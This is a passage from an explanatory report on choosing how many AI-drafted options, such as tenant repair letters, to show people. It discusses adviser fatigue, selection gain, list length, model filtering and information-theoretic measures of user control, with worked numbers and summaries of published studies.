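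Studies of car buyers and voters come closer to a long series of selections. Danziger and colleagues cite research on German car buyers, who accepted the manufacturer's default more often for features they chose later, especially after choosing among many alternatives. Meier and colleagues cite a study in which voters were more likely to choose the status quo after deciding more ballot questions. Both studies suggest that an adviser late in a sitting may accept whichever letter the assistant recommends. They do not show whether an adviser who keeps reading every letter judges less accurately.

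Speed is hard to interpret on its own. Andersson and colleagues did not predict how fatigue would affect the length of calls, because a tired nurse might ask fewer questions or take longer to understand the answers. Someone who speeds up but stays just as consistent has probably improved with practice. If they also become less consistent, reduced effort is a more likely explanation.

### Rater state bias

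Long sessions could also change what people prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that when people choose between answers to train AI models, their choices may reflect their own state as well as the quality of the answers. They propose that people who work under prolonged stress or read distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

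Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for testing some of them on public models, but they did not measure any raters. The prediction most directly about fatigue is that preference for validating answers rises with exposure to difficult content. Testing it would require companies' private data. Most of the evidence of strain they cite comes from content moderators, who screen violent or abusive material.

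Their calculations show why such a bias would matter if it exists. If people in an altered state make a share f of the judgments, and that state raises their chance of preferring a certain answer by δ, the overall preference for that answer rises by f × δ. If f is 20 percent and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Adding raters who work under the same conditions does not remove this shift.

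Raters who share conditions may also make correlated errors. If 1,000 people work in groups of 200 and their judgments have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent people. These numbers are illustrative because, according to the paper, nobody has directly measured this correlation among such raters.

An adviser who has read about fifteen evictions might similarly start to prefer angrier letters. The charity could check for this by showing the same two letters, one friendly and one stern, early to half of its volunteers and late to the other half. If many more people choose the stern letter late in the sitting, their preferences have shifted, even if each person's choices are perfectly repeatable.

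### Planning a sitting

The evidence does not support any particular limit on the number of selections, so the charity should run a test with its own task. It could ask volunteers to choose letters for twenty clients in each of two sittings a few days apart. It should shuffle the order of clients separately for each volunteer, so that the hard cases do not all fall at the end. It should also shuffle the eight letters in each list, so that a rise in choices of the top letter would be a sign that people have stopped reading.

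The charity can then add comparisons near the beginning and end of each sitting. Some should be ordinary pairs repeated at the same point in the other sitting, as a retest. Others should pair a letter with one that an expert considers clearly worse, for example because it gives the wrong legal deadline.

The table shows how well each check would detect a loss of about three points. In the first two rows, accuracy falls from 0.7 to 0.5 with no stable error. In the last row, accuracy stays at 0.7, but in 30 percent of selections late in the sitting, the volunteer takes the top letter without reading. The gain then falls to 7.0 points, almost the same as when noise lowers accuracy to 0.5. The last column gives the number of observations needed early in the sitting, and again late, to detect the change four times out of five.

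| Check | Early | Late | Observations needed at each point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice on a retest | 66% | 58% | about 540 |
| Better letter chosen from a pair 20 points apart | 92% | 79% | about 120 |
| Top letter chosen from a shuffled list of eight | 12.5% | 39% | about 40 |

Retests need the most data because even a rested volunteer changes many choices. Pairs with a known answer need less, but they reveal only the kinds of error the expert built into them. The numbers in the table are calculated for independent observations, which is another reason to recruit more volunteers.

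The charity should plot all three results by position in the sitting, pooling all the volunteers' selections in blocks of about five. It should fix the length of the sitting in advance and ask everyone to finish. If tired volunteers can leave early, the late results will come mainly from people who tire slowly, and the plot will not show the decline.

The charity can use the plot to set a stopping rule. For example, it could end sittings before volunteers start choosing the better letter in fewer than 85 percent of the 20-point pairs. A rate of 85 percent corresponds to an accuracy of 0.59 and a gain of 8.4 points from eight letters. A rule based on one person's recent mistakes would work badly. If volunteers stop after choosing wrongly in two of five such pairs, a fresh volunteer will stop needlessly 6 percent of the time, while one whose accuracy has fallen to 0.5 will stop only 28 percent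 of the time.

Stopping helps only if the adviser can make the remaining selections later or someone who isn't tired can take over. Postponing a selection until accuracy returns to 0.7 gains nearly three points, but sending a random letter instead of letting a tired adviser choose loses 7.1 points. A short break is easy to try, although the evidence for it is mixed. The parole judges ruled favorably more often after breaks, while the nurses' ratings showed no sign of change.

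After the pilot, the charity can stop shuffling the clients and put the most important selections where accuracy is highest. This may not be at the beginning, because people may need a few selections to get used to the task. Suppose one client faces eviction and another needs a minor repair, and each point of quality matters three times as much for the first client's letter. Choosing the eviction letter at an accuracy of 0.7 and the repair letter at 0.5, instead of the reverse, is worth as much as improving the repair letter by 5.7 points, and it takes no extra reading.

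## Choosing how many options to show and how varied they should be

An adviser with twelve and a half minutes for a client can read four letters slowly or thirty-two in a hurry. The best letter in a longer list is better than the best in a shorter one, but the adviser judges each letter less accurately when hurrying.

### A fixed attention budget

Suppose the adviser divides the time equally among k letters. If reading a letter for twice as long is like averaging two independent impressions, the variance of the noise is proportional to k. In units where the quality spread is 1, call this variance ck. The gain is then

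$$\text{gain} = \frac{m(k)}{\sqrt{1 + ck}}$$

A larger time budget means a smaller c. The tenant's noise is at its usual level when each letter gets 75 seconds. A budget of twelve and a half minutes would give ten letters 75 seconds each, and the noise would then equal the quality spread, so this budget corresponds to a c of 0.1.

| Letters (k) | Seconds per letter | Selector accuracy (ρ) | Gain (quality spreads) |
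|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 375 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 188 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 94 | 0.75 | 1.06 |
| 16 | 47 | 0.62 | 1.10 |
| 32 | 23 | 0.49 | 1.01 |
| 64 | 12 | 0.37 | 0.86 |

The gain is largest with thirteen letters, but any number from nine to twenty comes within about 2 percent of that. With four letters or sixty-four, the gain is about a fifth smaller. If the noise stayed constant as the list grew, the gain would have no peak. The gain eventually falls toward zero whenever the noise variance grows faster than the logarithm of the list length.

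This version overstates how accurately hurried readers judge letters, since nobody learns much from a 300-word letter in twelve seconds. It is more realistic to assume that the adviser spends the first 30 seconds finding out what a letter is about, and that only the time after that reduces the noise. The next table compares the two versions, with the noise set at 10 points for a 75-second reading in both.

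| Time budget (minutes) | c | Best number of letters | Gain (points) | Best number if the first 30 seconds don't count | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 6.4 | 3 | 4.7 |
| 6.25 | 0.2 | 10 | 8.9 | 5 | 8.2 |
| 12.5 | 0.1 | 13 | 11.0 | 9 | 10.9 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 19 | 13.2 | 15 | 13.5 |
| 62.5 | 0.02 | 33 | 16.2 | 29 | 16.8 |

Under the second assumption, showing too many letters reduces the gain more. With twelve and a half minutes, showing twenty letters gains 7.1 points instead of 10.8, and showing twenty-five gains nothing. All these numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured c for people reading AI drafts. Screening the letters first can also work better than dividing the time equally among them.

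### Describing the wish or searching the list

The tenant can also spend time telling the assistant more precisely what to write. Suppose one sentence about tone raises the average letter by five points and, because every letter now follows it, cuts the quality spread from 10 points to 8. With the usual noise, the letter chosen from four then averages 70.1 points instead of 67.3, which is as good as choosing from eight letters without the extra sentence. With sixteen letters the sentence helps less, raising the chosen letter's average from 72.5 to 73.8.

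Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, build a mathematical model of this trade-off. They represent a user's ideal product and every available product as directions in a space with d dimensions, one for each feature. A product is worth 1 to the user if it points in the same direction as the ideal and 0 if it is at right angles to it. The user sends an imprecise message about the ideal, the assistant recommends n products, and the user takes the best. The user's payoff is

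$$\text{value of the best product} - \lambda_s \ln n - \lambda_c I$$

where I is the amount of information in the message, and λ_s and λ_c are the costs of searching and communicating.

The best policy depends on how the assistant generates the list. In posterior sampling, each recommendation is a random draw from the assistant's beliefs about the user's ideal, which Dong and colleagues consider natural for a generative model. In tilted sampling, the assistant fixes how closely every recommendation matches the message and varies the recommendations only in other respects.

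Suppose the user's message has a match of 0.7 with their ideal. If the assistant makes one recommendation, it should be what the message describes, which is worth 0.7. A random draw from the assistant's beliefs, known as posterior sampling, has a match of about 0.7 with the message, so it is worth 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. With fifteen recommendations and fifteen features, the paper's approximation gives about 0.78 for posterior sampling and 0.80 for tilted sampling. Much of the benefit of a long list under posterior sampling therefore comes from offsetting randomness that the assistant added.

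Under posterior sampling, users often do best by partly describing their ideal and also looking through several recommendations. If describing it takes enough effort, as it does for a window shopper who doesn't know what they want, they do best by only looking through recommendations. Under tilted sampling with many features, users should rely entirely on whichever of the two takes less effort. Dong and colleagues mention long research reports as a case for a careful request and a single answer, because comparing several reports would take too much effort.

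The paper gives fifteen recommendations for fifteen features as an example of a realistic list. Its formula for the best list length is e^(αd), where d is the number of features, and it reports an α of 0.15 for plausible costs. With fifteen features, that gives about 9.5 recommendations. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since any α that rounds to 0.15 gives between 8.8 and 10.2, and fifteen would require an α of 0.18. The fifteen may come from a direct calculation, because the formula is exact only as the number of features grows without limit. Raising α by just 0.03 lengthens the list by more than half, so the formula is a poor way to pick an exact number.

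The model also makes long lists look better than they are for the tenant, because it assumes that the user always recognizes the best product and that the search cost depends on the logarithm of the number of options. Under the second assumption, going from two options to four adds as much search cost as going from 32 to 64, although the second step takes sixteen times as much extra reading for someone comparing letters.

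### When variety helps

Language models tend to repeat themselves, so asking for more varied letters may help more than asking for more letters. With the usual noise, raising the spread in quality from 10 points to 15 increases the gain from choosing among four letters by 5.6 points. Asking for this much variety is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the average quality of the letters by less than 5.6 points, or by less than 4.7 points when there are 20 points of noise.

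Variety doesn't help when the assistant adds weak letters only because they are different. Suppose four ordinary letters average 60 points, and the assistant adds four unusual ones that average 40. The tenant sends one of the unusual letters 8 percent of the time, and the average score of the letter sent falls from 67.3 points to 66.8. Four more ordinary letters would have raised it to 70.1. Yet the selection gain rises from 7.3 points to 16.8, because a random pick from the mixed list averages only 50. The quality of the letters people send is therefore a better measure than the gain for comparing lists of different kinds.

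A better method is to vary only what the tenant has not specified. In an extension of their model, Dong and colleagues divide the features into a group that is easy to describe and a group that is hard to describe. The assistant offers few versions of the first group, offers many of the second, and combines them. For the tenant, this could work as follows:

1. The tenant writes down what every letter must contain, such as the dates, the broken heating and the request for a month of reduced rent.
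2. The tenant lists two features that matter but are hard to decide in advance, such as tone and the use of housing law.
3. For each feature, the tenant picks levels that are far enough apart to notice. Tone could be friendly, neutral or stern, and the letter could cite the law or not.
4. The assistant writes one letter for each of the six combinations.
5. The tenant removes any letter that breaks the first step or that they would never send, and does not replace it just to keep six.
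6. The tenant picks the best remaining letter and asks for two or three new versions with the same tone and legal content.

Five features with three levels each would make 243 letters, so the tenant should specify as much as possible and vary only two or three features. The method comes from theory, and it can miss a good letter that differs in a way the tenant didn't think to list.

### A few options judged well or many judged badly

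By the gain formula, a person who judges two options perfectly gains 0.56 quality spreads. The best of 10,000 options is 3.85 spreads above the average, so a search through all of them can be very noisy and still do better, as long as its accuracy is above 0.15.

*Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) describes a case where the accuracy falls below that level. Some dating platforms have begun using AI imitations of their users, or clones, to find compatible pairs. In Liang's model, a person has many attributes and wants a partner who is as similar as possible. The person can either meet a few people and judge each one perfectly, or let a platform compare clones that reproduce every attribute with some error.

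Liang proves that some finite number of meetings always beats the platform, however many candidates it has. That number is 17 with one attribute and an error of 0.05 (on a scale where the farthest candidate is at distance 1), and it falls to two with enough attributes. In a simulation with an error variance of 0.05 per attribute, two meetings did better than a search over 10,000 clones once people differed on about 150 attributes.

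The errors add up as the number of attributes grows. With 150 attributes, they add about 15 to the squared distance between two clones, while the real difference between the two people adds at most 1. The clones that match best are then mostly those whose errors happened to cancel. Liang also conjectures that using the platform to make a shortlist would hardly help here, because the shortlisted people would be much like people chosen at random.

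Two meetings beat the platform by only a small margin, however. With 150 attributes, a random person is at an average distance of 0.993 and the better of two is at 0.990. Everyone is almost equally far away, so neither method achieves much. Liang acknowledges that the result also requires every attribute to matter and none to be predictable from the others. With few attributes, the platform does better than two meetings. A repair letter probably depends on a handful of features, so a noisy search over many drafts is more promising for the tenant than for someone seeking a partner. Liang finds that adding candidates can reduce the expected distance only so far, whereas the distance falls to zero as the clones become perfectly accurate.

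### Restricting people to a computed subset

In the experiments most similar to planning a list's length, a program removes unlikely options and a person chooses from the rest. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, had 2,751 people identify distorted pictures, each showing one of 16 kinds of animal or object. An image classifier scored all 16 categories for each picture, and people saw only the categories that scored above a cutoff. The cutoff is based on the scores that the classifier gave to the correct answers for 120 other pictures. If 95 percent of those scores are above the cutoff, a list made with it should contain the correct answer about 95 percent of the time.

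People working alone were right 76.0 percent of the time, and the classifier alone 84.8 percent. In the strict version, people had to choose from the list, while in the lenient version they could also choose something outside it. People were more accurate in the strict version at every competitive cutoff. In the lenient version, they chose wrongly from a list that contained the answer, or left such a list for a wrong answer, more often than they found the answer when the list lacked it. For all but the easiest pictures, people also did better with shorter lists, as long as the list contained the answer.

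A strict list makes success impossible when it leaves out the right answer. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study harm to people who would have succeeded alone but fail because of the list. If removing wrong options never causes a person to miss an answer they would otherwise have found, the harm rate is how often a person chooses correctly alone and the list omits that choice. For example, if clients find the best letter without help in 40 cases out of 100, and the filter would have removed it in five of those 40, the harm rate is 5 percent. The housing charity can estimate this rate from unaided choices before it gives anyone a filtered list. The researchers found a trade-off between this harm and average accuracy, so the list length that gives the most correct answers may not do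 the least harm.

The same approach can work for a series of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a forest fire by choosing one burning square at a time. An AI agent scored the squares, and players could choose only among those with scores close to the best. At the best setting, players did about 30 percent better than people with a free choice and 2.3 percent better than the agent alone, so most of the improvement came from the agent and the human choice added a little. The 2.3 percent may be slightly too high because of the optimizer's curse, since the researchers tried dozens of settings and reported the best one.

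In both experiments, the task had an objective score and the program did better at it than the people. But a program that ranks letters may be worse than the tenant at judging what the tenant wants, in which case a strict list could do more harm than good.

### Asking for a written reason

People can also judge the same number of options more carefully. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave university students eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal the students had just written. Four suggestions were sound, and the other four contained deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references or an irrelevant data source. All 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and a random half also had to write a brief reason each time.

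Students who wrote reasons accepted 41 percent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 percent for students who didn't. They also accepted 86 percent of the sound suggestions, compared with 81 percent for the other students, but this difference could be due to chance. Under the simplest Thurstone model, these rates imply that students who wrote reasons would rank a sound suggestion above a flawed one 82 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the other students.

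Among students who did not simply accept everything, writing reasons raised the median time from two minutes to almost five. The experiment cannot separate the effect of writing from that of spending longer on the decision. Many reasons were also shallow ("worth adding"), and students still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions. For the tenant, writing a reason for each of sixteen letters would be tedious, but writing a sentence about each of the last two or three would take little time and might expose a serious mistake.

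### Letting a model filter first

An assistant can write 64 letters and have a model choose the best four for the tenant to read. If the model's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the tenant's true standard, and its errors are unrelated to the tenant's, the tenant gains about 15.6 points, compared with 7.3 from reading four unfiltered letters and 12.5 from reading sixteen. The gain is still 12.6 points at a correlation of 0.3, but only about one point at −0.3. This correlation varies greatly between tasks, so the charity should measure it for letters. A filter also lets whoever designs it make much of the selection.

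Language models choose worse from long lists too. *Overwhelmed by Choice* tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, on medical cases with one correct diagnosis. The model was right 98.5 percent of the time with 5 options, 77.5 percent with 160 and 49.0 percent with 640.

Some decline in accuracy is normal as the list grows, even if a judge's noise stays the same. In the simplest Thurstone model, a judge who is right 98.5 percent of the time with 5 options would be right about 83 percent of the time with 160 and 72 percent with 640. With about 200 cases per test, the result for 160 options is only slightly worse than this prediction. The result for 640 is far worse, so the tested model's judgments seem to have become noisier as the list grew.

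Smaller models declined more steeply, and asking them to reason step by step did not prevent the decline. Adding irrelevant text to the request lowered accuracy much less than adding options did, which suggests that length alone is not the cause. Two remedies each raised a small model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points at 160 options. One splits the list into small groups, has the model pick a winner from each, and repeats this with the winners. The other shows the model the list in several shuffled orders and combines the answers. Both require more computation, but this usually costs less than the tenant's time is worth.

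### Deciding on a list length

The tenant or the charity can settle on a number as follows:

1. State everything that is easy to state, and have the assistant vary only what remains open.
2. Compare three or four drafts. If they seem equally good, check the facts and send one, or ask for more varied drafts.
3. Set a time limit and divide it by the time one careful reading takes. At 75 seconds a letter, twelve and a half minutes allow ten letters. The peak is flat enough that a more exact calculation isn't worthwhile.
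4. Stop earlier if the next letter would add less than the reading is worth.
5. Use a model to filter a larger batch only if its scores agree with the client's own judgments on a sample of letters. Have it compare small, shuffled groups, and add one or two randomly chosen drafts to the final list. If clients often prefer the random drafts, the filter is not working.
6. Before sending a letter, write a sentence on why it is better than the runner-up and check that it contains no false statements.
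7. If the charity will use the same assistant for many clients, it can use its randomized experiment to compare list lengths. Telling eight letters from sixteen would take about 170 clients per group, because the expected difference is only 2.4 points. If the charity can't run a test that large, it should offer eight, which saves each client ten minutes of reading.

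## Judging whether a longer list gives the person more control

A tenant can get a better letter without having more control over it. Control here means how much the result would change if the person's wishes changed. Suppose the assistant writes one excellent letter that would suit anyone and offers no alternatives. Every tenant does well, but each would send the same letter whatever they wanted.

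Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, illustrates the difference with a graduate named Jill, whose favorite career is civil engineering. She becomes an engineer whether that is her only option or one of many, but she has more freedom with many. Selection gain cannot measure this difference. In the drone experiment, for example, every student had the same goal, so the results do not show whether the students' choices would have matched their goals if those goals had differed.

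### Measuring control in bits

Mutual information measures how much one thing depends on another. For wishes and choices it is

$$I(\text{wish};\text{choice}) = H(\text{choice}) - H(\text{choice} \mid \text{wish})$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and a random pick from sixteen options has four. The first term measures how much choices vary overall, and the last measures how much they still vary among people with the same wish. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes mutual information as combining the variety of outcomes with control over them.

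If tenants pick at random from sixteen letters, their choices have four bits of variety. Knowing what a tenant wants does not help anyone predict the pick, so all four bits of uncertainty remain and control is zero. A measure of human responsibility in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) would instead attribute the whole random pick to the tenant, because it calculates the share of variation in the result that does not come from the automated system.

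Similar measures exist in research on artificial agents and in economics. According to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), Klyubin and colleagues introduced "empowerment" in 2005 as the most information an agent's actions can carry about what it observes next. *Measuring Freedom in Games* (Rommeswinkel, 2021) measures freedom as the mutual information between people's strategies and their outcomes. For example, Black passengers on the buses of Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s had a legal right to keep their seats, but only a handful insisted on it, because doing so risked arrest. Counting their legal options would therefore overstate their freedom.

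People also gain little control from influencing things that don't matter to their goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two robot assistants for a person who has one of four goals. The first lets the person flip seven switches unrelated to any of these goals, and the second lets the person reach every goal. Over three steps, the first assistant offers 9 bits of empowerment and the second offers 3.7. But the outcome carries two bits of information about the person's goal with the second assistant and none with the first. Similarly, a tenant who could choose among forty fonts would have many options but little control over what the letter achieves.

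### How many bits a choice carries

Calculating mutual information exactly requires knowing how often each wish leads to each choice. A simpler formula, which Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, credit to Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues, needs only the number of options k and the share P of people who pick the one they want:

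$$\text{bits} = \log_2 k + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{k-1}$$

It assumes each option is equally likely to be the wanted one and mistakes fall evenly on the others. With four letters, the uncertainty about which one a tenant will pick is two bits. If tenants pick the wanted letter 70 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent, 1.36 bits of uncertainty remain even when the wanted letter is known. Subtracting this from two bits leaves 0.64 bits of control.

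| Letters | Share who pick the wanted letter | Control (bits) | Most possible (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 0.39 | 1 |
| 4 | 70% | 0.64 | 2 |
| 16 | 40% | 0.68 | 4 |
| 16 | 35% | 0.53 | 4 |

With these illustrative rates, going from two letters to four increases tenants' control by a quarter of a bit, and going from four to sixteen adds almost nothing. If tenants find the letter they want among sixteen less than about 39 percent of the time, they have less control than with four.

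A tenant who picks the wrong one of two letters 85 percent of the time would also score 0.39 bits, because the choice still depends on what the tenant wants. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person reaches their goal 90 percent of the time. If the system then swaps the results, the person never reaches it, but the mutual information stays at 0.9 bits. For this reason they decline to call mutual information "control", though Rommeswinkel does interpret it that way. Reporting both the number of bits and the share of people who get what they want avoids the problem.

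Mistakes reduce control less when they are concentrated on a few wrong options than when they are spread evenly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the same expression as a lower limit on mutual information when all goals are equally likely. If tenants who want the friendliest letter mostly confuse it with the second-friendliest, they have more control than the table shows.

Even a person who always picks the best letter from a list supplies little of the letter's information. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's contribution as the share of a text's information that comes from their input. If a letter has 400 tokens that average one bit each, choosing it from sixteen options supplies at most four of its 400 bits, or 1 percent. Doubling the list adds at most one more bit. Telling the assistant whether to be friendly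 or stern also adds one bit, if the two are equally likely, and doesn't require the person to read more letters.

### The case for longer lists

If a tenant can ignore the letters they don't want, adding twelve letters to a list of four cannot reduce control. The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu went further in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990). They proved that three plausible axioms make the number of options the only measure of freedom:

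- Any two lists with a single option offer the same freedom.
- Two different options offer more freedom than either one alone.
- Adding the same new option to two lists does not change which one offers more freedom.

The proof starts with lists of one option. A list with only a friendly letter offers as much freedom as a list with only a short one. Adding a stern letter to both keeps them equal, so a list with a friendly and a stern letter offers as much freedom as a list with a short and a stern one. Repeating this step shows that all lists of two letters offer equal freedom, then all lists of three, and so on. The second and third axioms together imply that a longer list offers more freedom than a shorter one.

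The same steps imply that a train and a blue car offer exactly as much freedom as a red car and a blue car. This is a problem with counting, and Pattanaik and Xu themselves found the result counterintuitive. Mutual information avoids it if the two cars serve the same wishes. For example, if a list of sixteen letters contains only four distinct letters, each in four near-identical copies, it can carry at most two bits about what the tenant wants. When every option serves a different, equally likely wish and people choose perfectly, control is log₂ k, which ranks lists in the same order as counting.

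Another argument for long lists is that they can serve people with unusual wishes. A short list may serve most tenants well but contain nothing suitable for one whose landlord reads little English. Jayalath and colleagues account for this by multiplying the information conveyed by choosing from a list by the chance that the list contains what the person wants. Suppose someone is equally likely to want to say any of 1,000 words. A device that recognizes 50 of them perfectly conveys 0.28 bits per word on average, while one that recognizes all 1,000 with 50 percent accuracy conveys 3.98.

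Real devices show a similar difference. A brain implant with a 50-word vocabulary conveyed 6.4 percent of the information in ordinary spoken English, and a version with 125,000 words conveyed 72 percent. But the 50-word version conveyed 40 percent when Jayalath and colleagues judged it by the words that people with speech impairments most need. A short list can therefore do much better when its maker knows what people will ask for. A machine identifies the words in these devices, so the figures don't measure how well people cope with long lists.

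A short list also gives power to whoever makes it. Foster describes a version of Jill's story in which society removes civil engineering, the career she wanted, from her options before she chooses. She can still choose freely among the remaining careers. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) reports a related argument by Pozzi and Santoni de Sio that people who take part in a process don't have meaningful control if the system admits only certain preferences.

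### The case against longer lists

People have limited attention, so an option on the screen may not affect their choice. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) quotes an example in which Regina and Willy have the same options, but Regina reliably does what she decides, while Willy usually gives in to temptation. If freedom is measured by counting options, they are equally free. *Neutral freedom and freedom as control* extends rankings of freedom to people with imperfect control by treating their choices as lotteries. A tenant choosing among sixteen letters late at night may be more like Willy than Regina.

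As lists grow, people rely more on position, defaults and eye-catching features, which can influence their choices more than their wishes do. Suppose tenants who read all sixteen letters find the right one 70 percent of the time, but half of all tenants just send the top letter. If the top letter is unrelated to what the tenant wants, 38 percent send the right letter. Their choices carry 0.62 bits about their wishes and 1.17 bits about which letter was at the top, so whoever orders the list has almost twice as much influence as the tenant. With four letters that everyone reads, tenants have 0.64 bits of control and the order has no influence.

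The same calculation applies to a letter the assistant marks as recommended, or to one with bold headings. The tenant may not notice this influence, since they can still read and choose any letter on the list.

### Where the two sides part

Both sides can accept these calculations and still disagree about the facts. The case for longer lists assumes that ignoring extra options takes no effort. Foster states this assumption in a footnote, saying that more options are a benefit only if the added effort of deciding is not too large. In the attention-budget model's example, it is too large.

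Even if the tenant reads every letter with equal care, whether extra letters reduce control depends on how much the letters differ. The table uses the extended Bradley-Terry model with the tenant's usual noise. In each list, one letter fits the tenant's wish, and all the others are worse by the same amount.

| Advantage of the wanted letter | Control with 4 letters (bits) | With 8 letters | With 16 letters |
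|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 20 points | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| 30 points | 1.58 | 2.08 | 2.25 |

Lengthening the list from four letters to sixteen cuts the tenant's control in half when the letter they want is only 10 points better, but increases it when that letter is 30 points better.

These numbers assume that the short list always contains the letter the tenant wants. If its four letters are drawn at random from the sixteen the tenant might want, it contains the right one only a quarter of the time. By the rule that Jayalath and colleagues use, the control it gives then falls to 0.07, 0.25 and 0.39 bits, and the longer list is better in every row. For the list of four to give more control, it must contain the right letter at least half the time when the advantage is 10 points, and at least 90 percent of the time when it is 20 points. An assistant with good information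 about what the tenant wants might reach these rates, but one working from only a vague request probably would not.

Whoever orders the list has the most influence when people do not finish reading it. Shuffling the list takes that influence away from the assistant, but tenants who send the top letter then send a random one. Ordering the letters based on the tenant's request can increase the tenant's control, because the top letter then depends on what the tenant asked for.

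### Testing how well choices follow wishes

Experimenters can't observe people's wishes directly, so they can instead give people a goal and check whether they reach it. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) showed 277 people images that an AI model had produced and asked them to recreate each one by prompting the same model, with five attempts per image. Judges found the last attempt closer to the goal than the first 62 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent.

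Vafa and colleagues then had a language model rewrite people's first prompts without seeing the goal. With the same number of attempts, the best resulting image achieved 52 percent of the improvement that people's best attempts did. With twenty rewrites, it achieved 87 percent. Much of the apparent benefit of rewriting prompts can therefore come from producing several images and keeping the best. But an automatic measure picked the best image by comparing each one with the goal, so a person with noisy judgment would gain less from a long list than these figures suggest.

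In a second experiment with 500 people, some rewrote their prompts, while others repeatedly chose among their current image and two suggested variations. The variations were either random or made by a program that had learned to produce useful ones. For ordinary images, the final result was closer to the goal than the first in 55 percent of cases with rewriting, 62 percent with random variations and 74 percent with learned variations. This suggests that a series of short lists can work well. A choice among three images carries at most 1.6 bits, but four such choices can carry 6.3, more than a single choice among sixteen. Vafa and colleagues did not vary the number of suggestions, so the experiment cannot show whether longer lists would have done better.

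The housing charity could run that test with letters. It would write sixteen briefs, each describing a client's situation and aims, and have the assistant write a letter for each. An adviser would check that every letter suits its own brief best. Volunteers would each receive a random brief and one of these lists, also at random:

- four letters, including the right one
- the same four letters plus the other twelve
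- four letters that the assistant picks after reading the volunteer's one-sentence request
- sixteen letters made up of the right one, three others and three near-copies of each

If extra letters don't make choosing harder, volunteers with the first two lists should find the right letter equally often. The third list shows how often a short list leaves out what the person wants. The fourth shows whether near-copies do harm, provided the charity counts a copy of the right letter as correct. The charity should shuffle the order for most volunteers and use the assistant's own order for the rest. It can then measure how much the choice depends on which letter is at the top, using only the volunteers with shuffled lists.

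As with the drone results, accuracy alone would be misleading when the lists differ in length. Thompson, Blain-Moraes and Huggins (2013), in *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication*, criticize brain-computer interface research on this point, since 38 of 72 articles reported only accuracy. They recommend mutual information or a rate based on it, but warn that the data needed to calculate it exactly grows with the square of the number of options. Sixteen briefs and sixteen letters have 256 possible combinations, so with 400 choices, even volunteers who pick at random would appear to have roughly 0.4 bits of control.

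The simpler formula avoids most of this error. With 400 choices from each list length, the margin of error on the difference in control would be about 0.2 bits, which is too large to tell 0.64 bits from 0.53. The charity would need more volunteers if the lists turned out to be that close.

A letter may also satisfy several briefs. For this case, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a lower limit on control, based on how often people achieve their own goal and how often the same results would achieve a randomly chosen goal. If the chosen letters satisfy the volunteers' own briefs 70 percent of the time and a random brief 25 percent of the time, the volunteers have at least 0.64 bits of control.

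Volunteers with assigned goals have an easier task in one respect, because they know from the start what they are looking for. A real tenant may discover a better aim while reading, which is one of the benefits that defenders of long lists expect. To check for this, the charity could ask real tenants to write down their aims before they see any letters and again after they choose. If the aims change, an adviser could ask each tenant the next day which aims they still endorse.
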